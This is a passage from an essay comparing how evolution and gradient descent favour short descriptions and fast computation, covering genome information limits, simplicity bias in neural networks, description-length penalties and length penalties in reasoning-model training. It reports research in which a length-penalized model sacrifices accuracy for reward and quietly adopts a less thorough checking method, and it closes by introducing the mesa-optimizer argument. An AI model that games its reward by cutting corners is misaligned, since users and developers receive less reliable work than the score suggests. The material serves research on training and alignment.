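The objection has some merit, but multiplying fitness effects isn't enough to restore the speed limit. If each bad bit reduces fitness by 1%, the individuals with the most good bits are still the fittest, and the same half survives. MacKay's result fails only where improvements are useless without one another, as in Worden's own example. There, a new trait needs 40 bits and evolves in ten steps. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread before the next can begin, so the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. Steps that depend on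 each other must spread in sequence, but with recombination, improvements to unrelated traits can spread at the same time.

Hledík and colleagues go some way towards settling the dispute. Their definition of information covers an organism's traits as well as its DNA, which answers Worden's first complaint. They prove that the gain per generation is at most

$$kN\langle C \rangle$$

where $N$ is the population size, $\langle C \rangle$ is the average variation in fitness measured in bits, and $k$ is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. This is higher than the early limits by a factor of about $N$. The early limits hold when selection is very strong, because most of its effect then goes into making a variant spread quickly and little into determining which variant wins. When selection on each site is weak, the gain can approach the higher bound.

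With an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the formula gives a maximum of 600 bits per generation for humans. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the genome in a million generations, though Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. The true rate for a complex organ could therefore be anywhere from a fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits per generation.

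Worden estimates that animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations and assumes, for illustration, that brain design gains a tenth of a bit in each. The total is 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB, a sixth of what Yudkowsky allows for human wiring instructions. The human brain has expanded over only the last 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have existed. Worden concludes that it is mostly a larger version of a design we share with other primates, with very little that is new.

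Such a rate limit would restrict the length of the change, not the length of the result. If $x$ is the old design and $x'$ the new one, the limit favours a small $K(x' \mid x)$, the number of bits needed to describe the new design to a reader who already has the old one. This makes enlarging an existing circuit easier than inventing another, but a species that inherited needlessly long wiring instructions would gain nothing under the limit by shortening them.

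## Why mutation and gradient descent can both favour simple outcomes

In animals with small populations, the upkeep of a single bit of the genome affects fitness too little for evolution to economize on it. A different argument, about which variants mutation produces before selection acts on them, predicts a much stronger preference for short descriptions. It does not require the genome to be full or each extra bit to reduce fitness, and it applies in much the same form to the weights of a neural network.

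Suppose every genome has $n$ bits. Outcome A appears whenever 20 particular bits have the right values, and outcome B appears whenever 30 do. The other bits can take any value, so $2^{n-20}$ genomes produce A and $2^{n-30}$ produce B. A random genome is about a thousand times as likely to produce A as B. Each additional bit that an outcome requires halves its probability, as in the simplicity prior, even though all the genomes are the same length.

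If any of the four letters will do at a site that previously needed a particular one, four times as many genomes are suitable. Mutations at that site also no longer do harm, but in humans this benefit raises the odds that such a change will spread by only 0.02%.

### The bound and its conditions

The general result is due to Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. Their input–output map is any fixed procedure that turns an input, such as a genome, into an output, such as a body part. If $P(x)$ is the chance that a random input produces output $x$, then roughly

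$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, usually from a compression algorithm. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $x$.

The reasoning starts from a table that lists every output with its probability. A short program can build the table if it already has the map $f$ and the number of inputs $n$, because it only has to run the map on each input and count. A standard code then assigns each output a label of about $\log_2 (1/P(x))$ bits, so that common outputs get short labels. The label is a description of $x$ for anyone who has the map. The shortest description can't be longer than that, so

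$$K(x \mid f, n) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)} + \text{a constant}$$

Rearranging this shows that an output with a high probability must have a short description. To derive the usable bound, Dingle and colleagues assume that the map is simple, so that knowing it hardly shortens the description, and that compression gives a fair estimate of $K$. They support this last step with tests rather than a proof.

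One test used RNA, a chain of four chemical letters that folds back on itself. For chains of 55 letters, about $10^{33}$ sequences fold into only about $10^{13}$ patterns of paired letters. Dingle and colleagues estimated $a = 0.32$ and $b = 3.2$. For a pattern with a complexity score of 50, the bound is

$$2^{-0.32 \times 50 - 3.2} = 2^{-19.2}$$

or about one random sequence in 600,000. For a score of 100 it is $2^{-35.2}$, or one in 40 billion.

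Each point on this scale lowers the bound by only 20%, whereas each bit in the simplicity prior halves the probability. The rates differ because the scale exaggerates complexity. The most complex patterns score about 135, but 43 bits are enough to number $10^{13}$ patterns. The constant $a$ is the ratio of 43 to 135, so multiplying a score by $a$ corrects for the exaggeration, and each bit of the corrected score halves the bound.

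The map must also have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, be nonlinear, and not produce many outputs that only look random, like the digits of π. For brains, the most important condition is that the map be simple. Dingle and colleagues give an example of a map that isn't simple, which multiplies a string of 32 bits by a grid of random 1s and −1s and records the sign of each result. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs account for over half the inputs, so the bias is strong, but the common outputs are no simpler than the rest. The accidental details of the grid determine which outputs are common. When the researchers filled the grid by shifting one simple row a step at a time, a bias towards simple outputs appeared.

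The map from RNA sequence to folded shape is simple because the same physics applies to a chain of any length. The map from genome to brain is development, which involves the egg's proteins and the interactions of many kinds of cell, and may contain a great many accidental details. If it does, mutation would favour brains that are easy to specify given the machinery of development, but these brains may not look simple in any other way.

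### Evidence from evolved structures

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, looked for this bias in nature. They began with 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of bound protein units. They measured a cluster's complexity by the number of different binding surfaces it needs. Among clusters of six units, the common arrangements needed few surfaces and were far more symmetric than a typical possible arrangement.

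Symmetric clusters might work better. To separate the two explanations, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together at their edges. The genome was a string of 384 bits describing up to 16 kinds of tile, and every shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the maximum fitness. The 17 most symmetric of these shapes are roughly a millionth of the total of about 13 million, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

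The genome couldn't shrink in this simulation, so the preference didn't come from deleting DNA. The evolved shapes appeared about as often as they did in a sample of 100 million random genomes without selection. The number of genomes that produce each shape therefore explains most of the result, and selection for shapes that survive mutation well can explain only the rest.

Results for RNA were similar. Chains of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million patterns, but the 40,554 natural sequences in a database fold into only 17,603 of these, mostly simple ones. How often a pattern occurs in the database correlates with how often random sequences produce it (0.71). For chains of 100 letters, sorted into fewer than twenty broad shapes, the correlation is 0.92.

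The last system was a mathematical model of cell division in yeast, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters. The researchers varied the parameters and recorded how the level of one molecular complex rose and fell. Simple curves were the most common, and the curve found in normal yeast was both the simplest and the most common. This is weaker evidence than the rest because it concerns a single curve, and because the researchers drew each parameter from between a quarter and twice its natural value, which alone may have made the natural curve common.

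Johnston and colleagues call their explanation for these results the "arrival of the frequent". Selection can act only on variants that exist. If mutation produces one design every ten generations and a slightly better one every million, the first will probably spread through the population before the second appears.

However, selection can outweigh the count. In the odds formula for genetic drift, a circuit that raises fitness by 0.1% in an effective population of 10,000 gains a factor of $e^{40}$, or about $2^{58}$, in its long-run odds. That offsets about 58 extra bits of description if mutation can reach both circuits and evolution has time to move between them. The count therefore matters most when two circuits serve the animal almost equally well, or when the better one is so rare that it never arises.

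Johnston and colleagues did not study brains or wiring diagrams. They point to related findings on teeth, leaves and the sequences of cell divisions that build an embryo. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program draws from a few numerical "genes". But according to that paper, clear evidence is likely to be harder to find in development than in molecules, because development is less tractable and the data are scarcer.

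Johnston and colleagues say that their argument may not hold for traits that depend on many sites in the genome, since mutation may change such traits about equally in every direction. Many features of a brain, such as the size of a region, probably depend on many sites. The bias towards simple outcomes is therefore more likely to explain how new designs originate, for instance why a cortex might come to repeat one module, than how evolution later adjusts them.

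### Networks with random weights

In a neural network, the weights are the input to the map and the function that the network computes is the output. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. That gives 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions. In a sample of ten billion random networks, some functions came up many times, and all the common ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no function twice. The researchers found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They note that the bound describes the form a bias will take if a map has one, but doesn't prove that the map is biased.

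In practice, networks get their weights from training rather than random draws, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested whether training affects the bias towards simple functions. It studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. For each function that fits the training data perfectly, the researchers compared how often SGD arrives at it with how often random weights produce it. The two probabilities agreed closely, and the researchers concluded that SGD isn't the main source of the bias.

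Networks might still generalize well for a reason unrelated to their bias towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility by varying the strength of the bias. In networks with a certain type of unit, larger random starting weights weaken the bias. The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. The strongly biased networks predicted simple target functions well, and the weakly biased ones did considerably worse. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger starting weights also hurt performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

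The weakly biased networks failed even though they still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function has probability $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and all complexities are about equally likely. If the probability were $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, the total probability at complexity $K$ would grow as $2^{0.1K}$, and functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

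In evolution too, a simple brain could be far more likely to arise than any particular complex one. The typical result could still be complex, because there are many more possible complex brains than simple ones.

### Architecture or optimizer

If random weights already favour simple functions, the bias comes from the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) takes this view, citing work on untrained networks. It points in particular to ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative input and leaves positive input unchanged. The bias isn't always useful, and the researchers improved results on some tasks by using a learned type of unit instead.

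Experiments comparing random weights with training had given contradictory answers. Peleg and Hein drew random networks until one fitted the training data, and found that it generalized worse than a trained one. Yang and colleagues used methods from physics to estimate the proportion of good solutions, and found that typical solutions were often as good as trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the first experiment had used at most 32 training examples and the second many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, using networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how accurate a typical network is on new images if it fits the training images perfectly.

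The table shows the accuracy of their basic network on new images.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The accuracy gap shrinks in most of their comparisons, but on MNIST this is partly because both methods approach 100%. The random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so training's relative advantage grows. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The architecture supplies much of the bias, but gradient descent adds something random sampling lacks.

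A theorem explains how an architecture can do this with ordinary, continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large ReLU network, $W$ units wide and $D$ layers deep, with weights drawn evenly from all the settings that fit the data. They suppose that a smaller network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, could explain the same data. The chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is then at most about

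$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

for $n$ training examples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The large network can contain the small one and have many units left over. Those spare units can have almost any incoming weights, as long as the units barely affect the useful ones. If $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$ and $w = 10$, the large network has about 10 million weights, but only the 100,000 or so that lead into the useful units have to be right. Far more settings of the weights therefore contain a small working network than fit the data in some complicated, accidental way.

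Both results concern networks far smaller or more idealized than current AI systems. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces.

### Where volume and description length come apart

The bound is an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a sign of this kind of bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the outputs that fall furthest below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs must be small.

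Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task needs 100 identical modules and that setting up one module correctly takes 50 bits. A genome that encodes wiring rules can describe the module once and add perhaps 20 bits for "make 100 copies", so about one genome in $2^{70}$ succeeds. An ordinary neural network stores every connection separately, so all 100 copies have to be right, and only one setting of the weights in $2^{5{,}000}$ succeeds. The finished circuit has the same short description in both cases, but random weights are far less likely to produce it.

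So the small network in Madhow and Wang's theorem is simple in a different sense from a brain grown by a short rule. Their result favours functions that need few units. A large, regular circuit needs many units, and its regularity doesn't increase the number of weight settings that produce it. Designers can change this by building repetition into the architecture, as in a convolutional network.

In the comments on Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, one reader argued that behaviours with short descriptions fill more of the space of possible weights. Gradient descent starts from a random point, so it would tend to end up in one of these larger regions, even though nothing in the process measures description length. Another reader replied that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, a measure of size, and that a low norm isn't the same as a short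 description.

The second participant offered a counterexample. If the whole model is one $N \times N$ grid of numbers that multiplies its input, the shortest description of its behaviour is usually the grid itself. Some grids are simpler, such as those that lose part of the input, but a random grid almost never is. The pressure towards short descriptions would then be negligible.

The counterexample is correct, but its map has no redundancy, since every grid computes a different function. Dingle and colleagues exclude such maps from the start. In a deep network, many weight settings compute the same function, and the experiments with random weights support the first participant's view, at least for small networks. The example does show that simpler functions take up more volume only when the architecture provides the right kind of redundancy.

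The claim about norms is harder to assess because it depends on which norm one means. Vendrov suggests in another comment that gradient descent selects for weights with a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. But this norm can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the norm but none of the network's outputs.

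*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring the function instead of the weights. It approximates the function with a polynomial and counts high-degree terms as complexity. This measure also differs from description length. For example, the rule that checks whether the number of 1s is odd is very short, but for $n$ inputs it takes a polynomial of degree $n$. In experiments, a large volume of weights, a low norm, a low degree and a short description often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others.

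### Penalizing description length directly

One study added a real penalty for description length. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, minimized

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and $|D:H|$ is the number of bits needed to encode the training data with the help of the network's predictions. The code for the network covers its units, its connections and its weights, which it writes as fractions. A weight of 1/10 is therefore cheap, while 0.02234 is smaller but expensive, because it has to be written as 1,117/50,000.

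The researchers compared this with two standard penalties. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. Both favour small weights, regardless of how many digits they have.

Each network had to predict the next symbol in an artificial language. In the simplest language, every string was a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Other languages consisted of matching brackets, nested sums or sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Every search started from a network that already solved the task almost perfectly, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep a good solution.

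The first search used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to the weights and architecture of a population of networks and kept the better-scoring ones. The table shows how far the final network's prediction loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | Size cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
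| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The penalty on description length did best on every language. It also shortened some of the starting networks. The toy English network shrank from 870 bits to 414, but grew to over 1,200 under L1 and L2. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, the description-length penalty still did about as well as the others or better on every task, though the differences on the three simplest languages were small.

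The runs in the last column of the table limited description length without penalizing it, a distinction the argument about the genome depends on. The limit was about three times the starting network's description length. The networks grew until they reached it, and used the extra space to memorize accidental features of the training strings. Random mutation and selection did not shorten descriptions by themselves in these runs. If the counting argument favoured simple networks here, its effect was weaker than the reward for fitting a fixed set of examples.

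Abudy and colleagues then tried gradient descent on three of the languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. They couldn't use the description-length penalty because the length of a fraction changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. They conclude that penalizing description length works with any search method, but their experiments show this only for genetic search.

Gradient descent made the weights much longer to describe. For the language of a's and b's, their description grew from about 274 bits to over 5,500. Most of this growth probably came from small adjustments that turn a neat fraction into a long decimal, since the network's predictions hardly changed. With no penalty, the test loss rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points on any of the three languages. The standard penalties raised the loss more than gradient descent itself did. The largest increase, from 0.8% to 5.0%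 above the optimum, came with L1 on the bracket task.

The study is good evidence that ordinary training puts no pressure on weights to have short exact descriptions, and that L1 and L2 penalties are poor substitutes for such pressure. It is much weaker evidence on whether training favours simple functions, because every run of gradient descent started from a nearly perfect network, so the results don't show which function training would find from random weights. The researchers also used only one strength for each standard penalty and one random seed.

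### Evolution and gradient descent side by side

The contrast between evolution and gradient descent is therefore less a matter of whether they favour simplicity than of which kind they favour.

| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored | DNA from which the embryo's own machinery grows a brain | The individual weights, shared between connections only if the architecture says so |
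| What limits it | The upkeep of each functional site, which is weak in small populations, and the rate at which selection can add information | The number and precision of the weights and the computation available per step, all of which designers fix in advance |
| Why simple outcomes are common | More genomes produce them, so mutation finds them more often | More settings of the weights produce them, and the optimizer adds biases of its own |
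| Kind of simplicity favoured | Growth rules that depend on few DNA sites, including rules that repeat a module many times | Functions that leave most weights free, plus small weights if there is an L1 or L2 penalty |
| Evidence | Strong for RNA and protein complexes, indirect for development, absent for brains | Strong for small networks, much less certain for the largest models |

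## Whether evolution and gradient descent charge for computing time

The fitness lost to copying errors in a gene doesn't depend on how long the gene's instructions take to carry out. At the human mutation rate used earlier, the loss is about five parts in a million for a gene with 1,000 functional sites, whether the gene helps to build a reflex that takes a fraction of a second or starts a period of learning that lasts twenty years. (Parents who reproduce late pass on more mutations, but this affects every site alike.) The number of genomes that produce a given circuit doesn't depend on the circuit's speed either. The bottleneck does resemble a simplicity prior in that neither takes computing time into account.

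A genome can therefore be shorter if the animal does some of the work after birth. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map out of these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but a rat makes a new map in every new environment. Its genome only has to specify a way of making maps, which is much shorter than a map of every place a rat might live.

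Natural selection selects against slow computation because an animal that is slow to grow up, learn or react is less likely to survive and leave descendants. Upkeep alone would not limit how much work a genome could postpone.

### Growing, learning and deciding

A brain's running time can mean the time it takes to grow, the time the animal then needs to become competent, or the time a competent animal takes to make one decision. Selection acts on these times differently, partly because an animal grows up once but makes decisions all its life.

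Slow growth mainly means that parents have to feed or guard their young for longer and that the young breed later. Slow learning is more dangerous, because the animal has to survive while it still performs poorly. Zador notes that many animals function well within about 12 days of birth, and that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months, whereas humans may spend longer learning than any other animal. Animals often have to make individual decisions before a predator or rival acts, and thinking also uses energy.

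A short inherited program can lead to fast decisions if the slow computation happens early in life. In the maze example, the careful search took 60 bits and $2^{16}$ steps. Suppose an animal can do a thousand steps a second and its maze never changes. If it searches afresh every time, it needs 66 seconds to choose a route. If it searches once when young and remembers the 60 turns, it can recall them in less than a tenth of a second. The remembered turns are stored in its synapses, so they don't lengthen the genome, though the genome does need instructions for remembering.

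The early clocks also have limits. The crude search was 10 bits shorter than the careful one, but it would take about 2,300 years even at a billion steps a second, so no animal could use it, however strongly selection favoured a shorter genome.

### The price of slow learning

Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to explain why selection should favour ability at birth. If $p(t)$ is the chance that an animal is still alive at time $t$, and $c(t)$ is the share of its responses that are correct, then

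$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1 - s(1 - c(t))]$$

Here $s$ is the chance that an animal that gets everything wrong dies in one time step. An animal that gets half of its responses wrong runs half that risk. When the risks are small, the equation gives

$$\ln p(T) \approx -s \sum_{t<T} (1 - c(t))$$

so survival depends on the total of the animal's mistakes.

Their digit-reading networks can stand in for the animals, since they have different scores at birth. Suppose that $s$ is 1% per day, that every animal ends up 98% correct, and that each day of practice closes a tenth of the remaining gap (these rates are invented). All the animals then follow the same learning curve from different starting points, as the compressed networks did on CIFAR-10. The table gives each animal's mistakes as the equivalent number of days of getting everything wrong, excluding mistakes that a mature animal would also make.

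| Numbers in genome | Correct at birth | Head start | Mistakes while learning | Survival relative to an animal mature at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | none | 8.8 days | 91.6% |
| 613 | 79% | 15 days | 1.9 days | 98.1% |
| 1,973 | 94% | 29 days | 0.4 days | 99.6% |

The first 613 numbers save 15 days of learning and raise survival by 7%. The next 1,360 save almost as many days but raise survival by only 1.5%, because by then the animal makes far fewer mistakes.

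Even so, the larger genome improves survival far more than its upkeep lowers fitness. At 32 bits each, 1,360 numbers fill about 22,000 functional sites, and keeping those sites intact lowers fitness by about 0.011%. The gain in survival is about 140 times as large. The loss would exceed the gain only if a day of getting everything wrong carried less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of death. So the fitness lost to keeping DNA intact is a poor explanation for why animals leave so much to learning. A likelier reason is that mutation has to produce the right genes and selection has to spread them, which may take a very long time for a complex skill.

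Within several dozen generations in Shuvaev and colleagues' simulation, animals with innate skill completely replace those that have to learn everything. The invented rates above give a similar result. If animals with the largest genome and animals with no genome begin in equal numbers, the share with no genome falls to about 5% after 36 generations.

The researchers caution that their model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Parental care may be part of the reason, since it lowers $s$ and makes mistakes less dangerous, though the parents then bear some of the burden. The model also assumes that innate skill and learning lead to the same mature performance, which is often untrue.

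### When learning is worth the wait

Zador compares two species. Species X is born with 98% of its mature performance, while species Y is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If they are otherwise alike, X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. But Y can win if learning eventually makes it perform better than X. This is likely when the environment changes within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

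An animal that learns slowly can still outperform one that starts out better, if it ends up slightly more accurate and lives long enough. Suppose a learner starts at 10% correct and ends at 99%, while its competitor starts at 94% and ends at 98%. With the learning rate used above, the learner's early mistakes add up to 8.9 days and its competitor's to 0.4. The learner then makes up a hundredth of a day every day, so it needs about 850 days to catch up. A monkey could live long enough to do this, but an insect that lives for a few weeks could not. This fits Zador's observation that insects and other short-lived animals rely mostly on innate behaviour.

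A long childhood is therefore weak evidence that evolution doesn't select against long computing times. Each extra month may greatly reduce fitness, but selection may still favour a long childhood because the abilities it gives the adult increase fitness by more.

### One bit against one doubling

Levin complexity increases by one bit each time the running time doubles, whether from one second to two or from one year to two. By contrast, an animal's chance of surviving a helpless period falls by the same fraction with each extra day. If the animal is helpless for $T$ days, with a risk $r$ of dying on each of them, it survives with probability of about $e^{-rT}$, so the logarithm of its survival probability falls linearly with time.

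The two pressures can be put into one formula with the help of earlier results. If the counting argument applies to brains, which nobody has yet shown, each bit that a design requires halves its odds. The formula for genetic drift turns a loss of fitness into long-run odds. Together they give a design with description length $K$ a weight of roughly

$$2^{-K} \, e^{-4N_e rT}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size. On the scale of Levin complexity, the total charge is

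$$K + \frac{4N_e}{\ln 2}\, rT \quad \text{instead of} \quad K + \log_2 T$$

With an effective population of 10,000 and a risk of 1% per day, one bit is equivalent to about two and a half minutes of helplessness. The table compares the two formulas' penalties for doubling a period of helplessness.

| Period before doubling | Levin's charge | Selection's charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
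| 1 minute | 1 bit | 0.4 bits |
| 1 hour | 1 bit | 24 bits |
| 1 day | 1 bit | about 580 bits |

Selection penalises computing time less than Levin's measure does when the time is measured in seconds, and far more when it is measured in days. The figures depend on the invented risk, and they assume that mutation can reach both designs and that evolution has time to move between them. But the risk would have to be hundreds of times lower before the penalty for doubling the time from one day to two fell to one bit. If upkeep were the only thing favouring short descriptions, one bit would matter only as much as 0.02 seconds of helplessness.

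Selection can therefore penalize long descriptions and slow brains at the same time, because the two penalties arise in different ways. Asking whether simplicity or speed is favoured makes sense for the bottleneck, which depends on length alone. The claim that evolution favours short programs over fast ones mistakenly attributes this property of the bottleneck to evolution as a whole.

### A fixed budget for each forward pass

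An artificial neural network normally turns an input into an output in one forward pass, in which signals go through each layer once, in order. In a standard network, the number of layers and the amount of calculation in each are the same for every input. This limits computing time but doesn't reward using less of it. If a 50-layer network has worked out the answer by the tenth layer, finishing early has no benefit, because the other 40 layers run anyway. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform can't be done in one pass.

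The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes training as adjusting the parameters of a computation with, for example, at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step. The lookup table for the maze would fit easily into such a network. The careful search would not fit, because it takes 65,536 sequential steps, although a version that explored many junctions at once might.

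Computation can still be scarce within the cap. Units used for one calculation aren't available for another, so a wasteful circuit may displace a useful one. This creates some pressure during training towards circuits that use fewer units, but only if the network has little spare capacity.

A deeper network takes longer to train and run, so designers consider computing time when they choose the number of layers, before gradient descent begins.

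### Models that choose how long to think

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer. They produce it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another forward pass that can use all the earlier tokens. A network with 50 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to 500,000 steps in sequence, enough for the careful search. The network's output determines when it stops, so training can now change its running time by changing its weights.

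Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model isn't penalised for thinking longer, up to the maximum length, and its text tends to grow. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fix software and found that its reasoning became longer with each round of training, so each further round needed more computation.

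Many developers therefore penalize length. For a correct answer of $n$ tokens, three common rewards are

$$\text{linear: } 1 - \gamma n \qquad \text{logarithmic: } 1 - \alpha \ln\frac{n}{N} \qquad \text{cap: } \begin{cases} 1 & n \le N \\ 0 & n > N \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is an allowance and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer earns nothing. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) treats the linear version as the most straightforward.

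Kim and colleagues used the logarithmic version, which applies only after the reasoning exceeds its allowance. Each further doubling of length then lowers the reward by the same amount, just as each doubling of running time adds the same amount to Levin complexity. The penalty kept the reasoning from getting longer, and performance did not noticeably drop. However, it resembles only the time term of Levin's measure, because the reward does not penalize the description length of the weights.

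Other developers combine these rewards or let the user choose the length of reasoning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear penalty together with a hard budget, beyond which a correct answer earns no reward for being correct. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes the difference between the target and the actual length, so a model can lose reward by thinking too little. Whether gradient descent favors short or long reasoning therefore depends on the reward the developer chooses.

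### What length penalties do to accuracy

A badly chosen penalty on response length can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with about a billion parameters solved school arithmetic problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 training steps, the average response had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

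By its own reward, however, the model had improved:

$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 = 0.147$$

$$0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 = 0.209$$

The model gained more by saving tokens than it lost by giving fewer correct answers. Like an animal in a very dangerous place, it did better by acting quickly, even though it was often wrong.

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this. *HMPO* (2026) rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. Another approach penalizes length more on problems the model usually solves, which leaves it more time for hard ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step helps the model reach the right answer and penalizes the least helpful steps most. This shortened the reasoning by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3%. The adaptive penalty in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) shortened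 the responses of two larger models by 28% and 40%, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the form of the penalty matters less than the training method. In earlier work the plain cap had often reduced accuracy, but after they changed how training compares and selects the model's attempts, it shortened responses by over 70% with no loss of accuracy. More elaborate penalties then changed the balance between length and accuracy but gave no better combination of the two. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic example, because under a cap a quick wrong answer earns no more than a slow wrong answer.

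With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model first learned to write much less, then lengthened its reasoning again until it used all 4,000. A penalty for each token would have favored staying below the limit.

Shorter reasoning can even be more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. One model with 4 billion parameters scored 24.7% on a hard mathematics contest when a penalty held it to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% with no penalty and over 12,000 tokens. A smaller model did about as well with no penalty as with the best penalty, so the best length varies.

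Nohara and colleagues also looked at the answer each model gave most often to a problem. With longer reasoning, this answer was right more often, but single attempts differed from it more often. Long reasoning still helps if one makes many attempts and takes the most common answer. For a single attempt, some of the extra computation is wasted or harmful, even when nothing penalizes computing time.

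Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model has switched to a different method. For their write-up *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a colleague trained a model on mathematics with a penalty on the length of correct answers, and its score on a mathematics contest stayed about as high. They then gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, while the penalized model was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, the penalized model checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes.

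With about 100 attempts per model, the difference could be partly luck. But a penalty on time should produce this kind of change, from a slow, thorough procedure to a faster, less reliable one. When the researchers told the penalized model to work step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it could still use the slower method but no longer did so by default.

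## What the human case shows about optimizers inside trained models

The compression argument for mesa-optimizers (Hubinger et al., 2019) extends the maze example to whole policies, or rules for choosing actions. If a task needs a complicated policy, a base optimizer that favours short descriptions can encode a way to search for the policy instead of the policy itself. Humans are the standard example of an optimizer produced this way.

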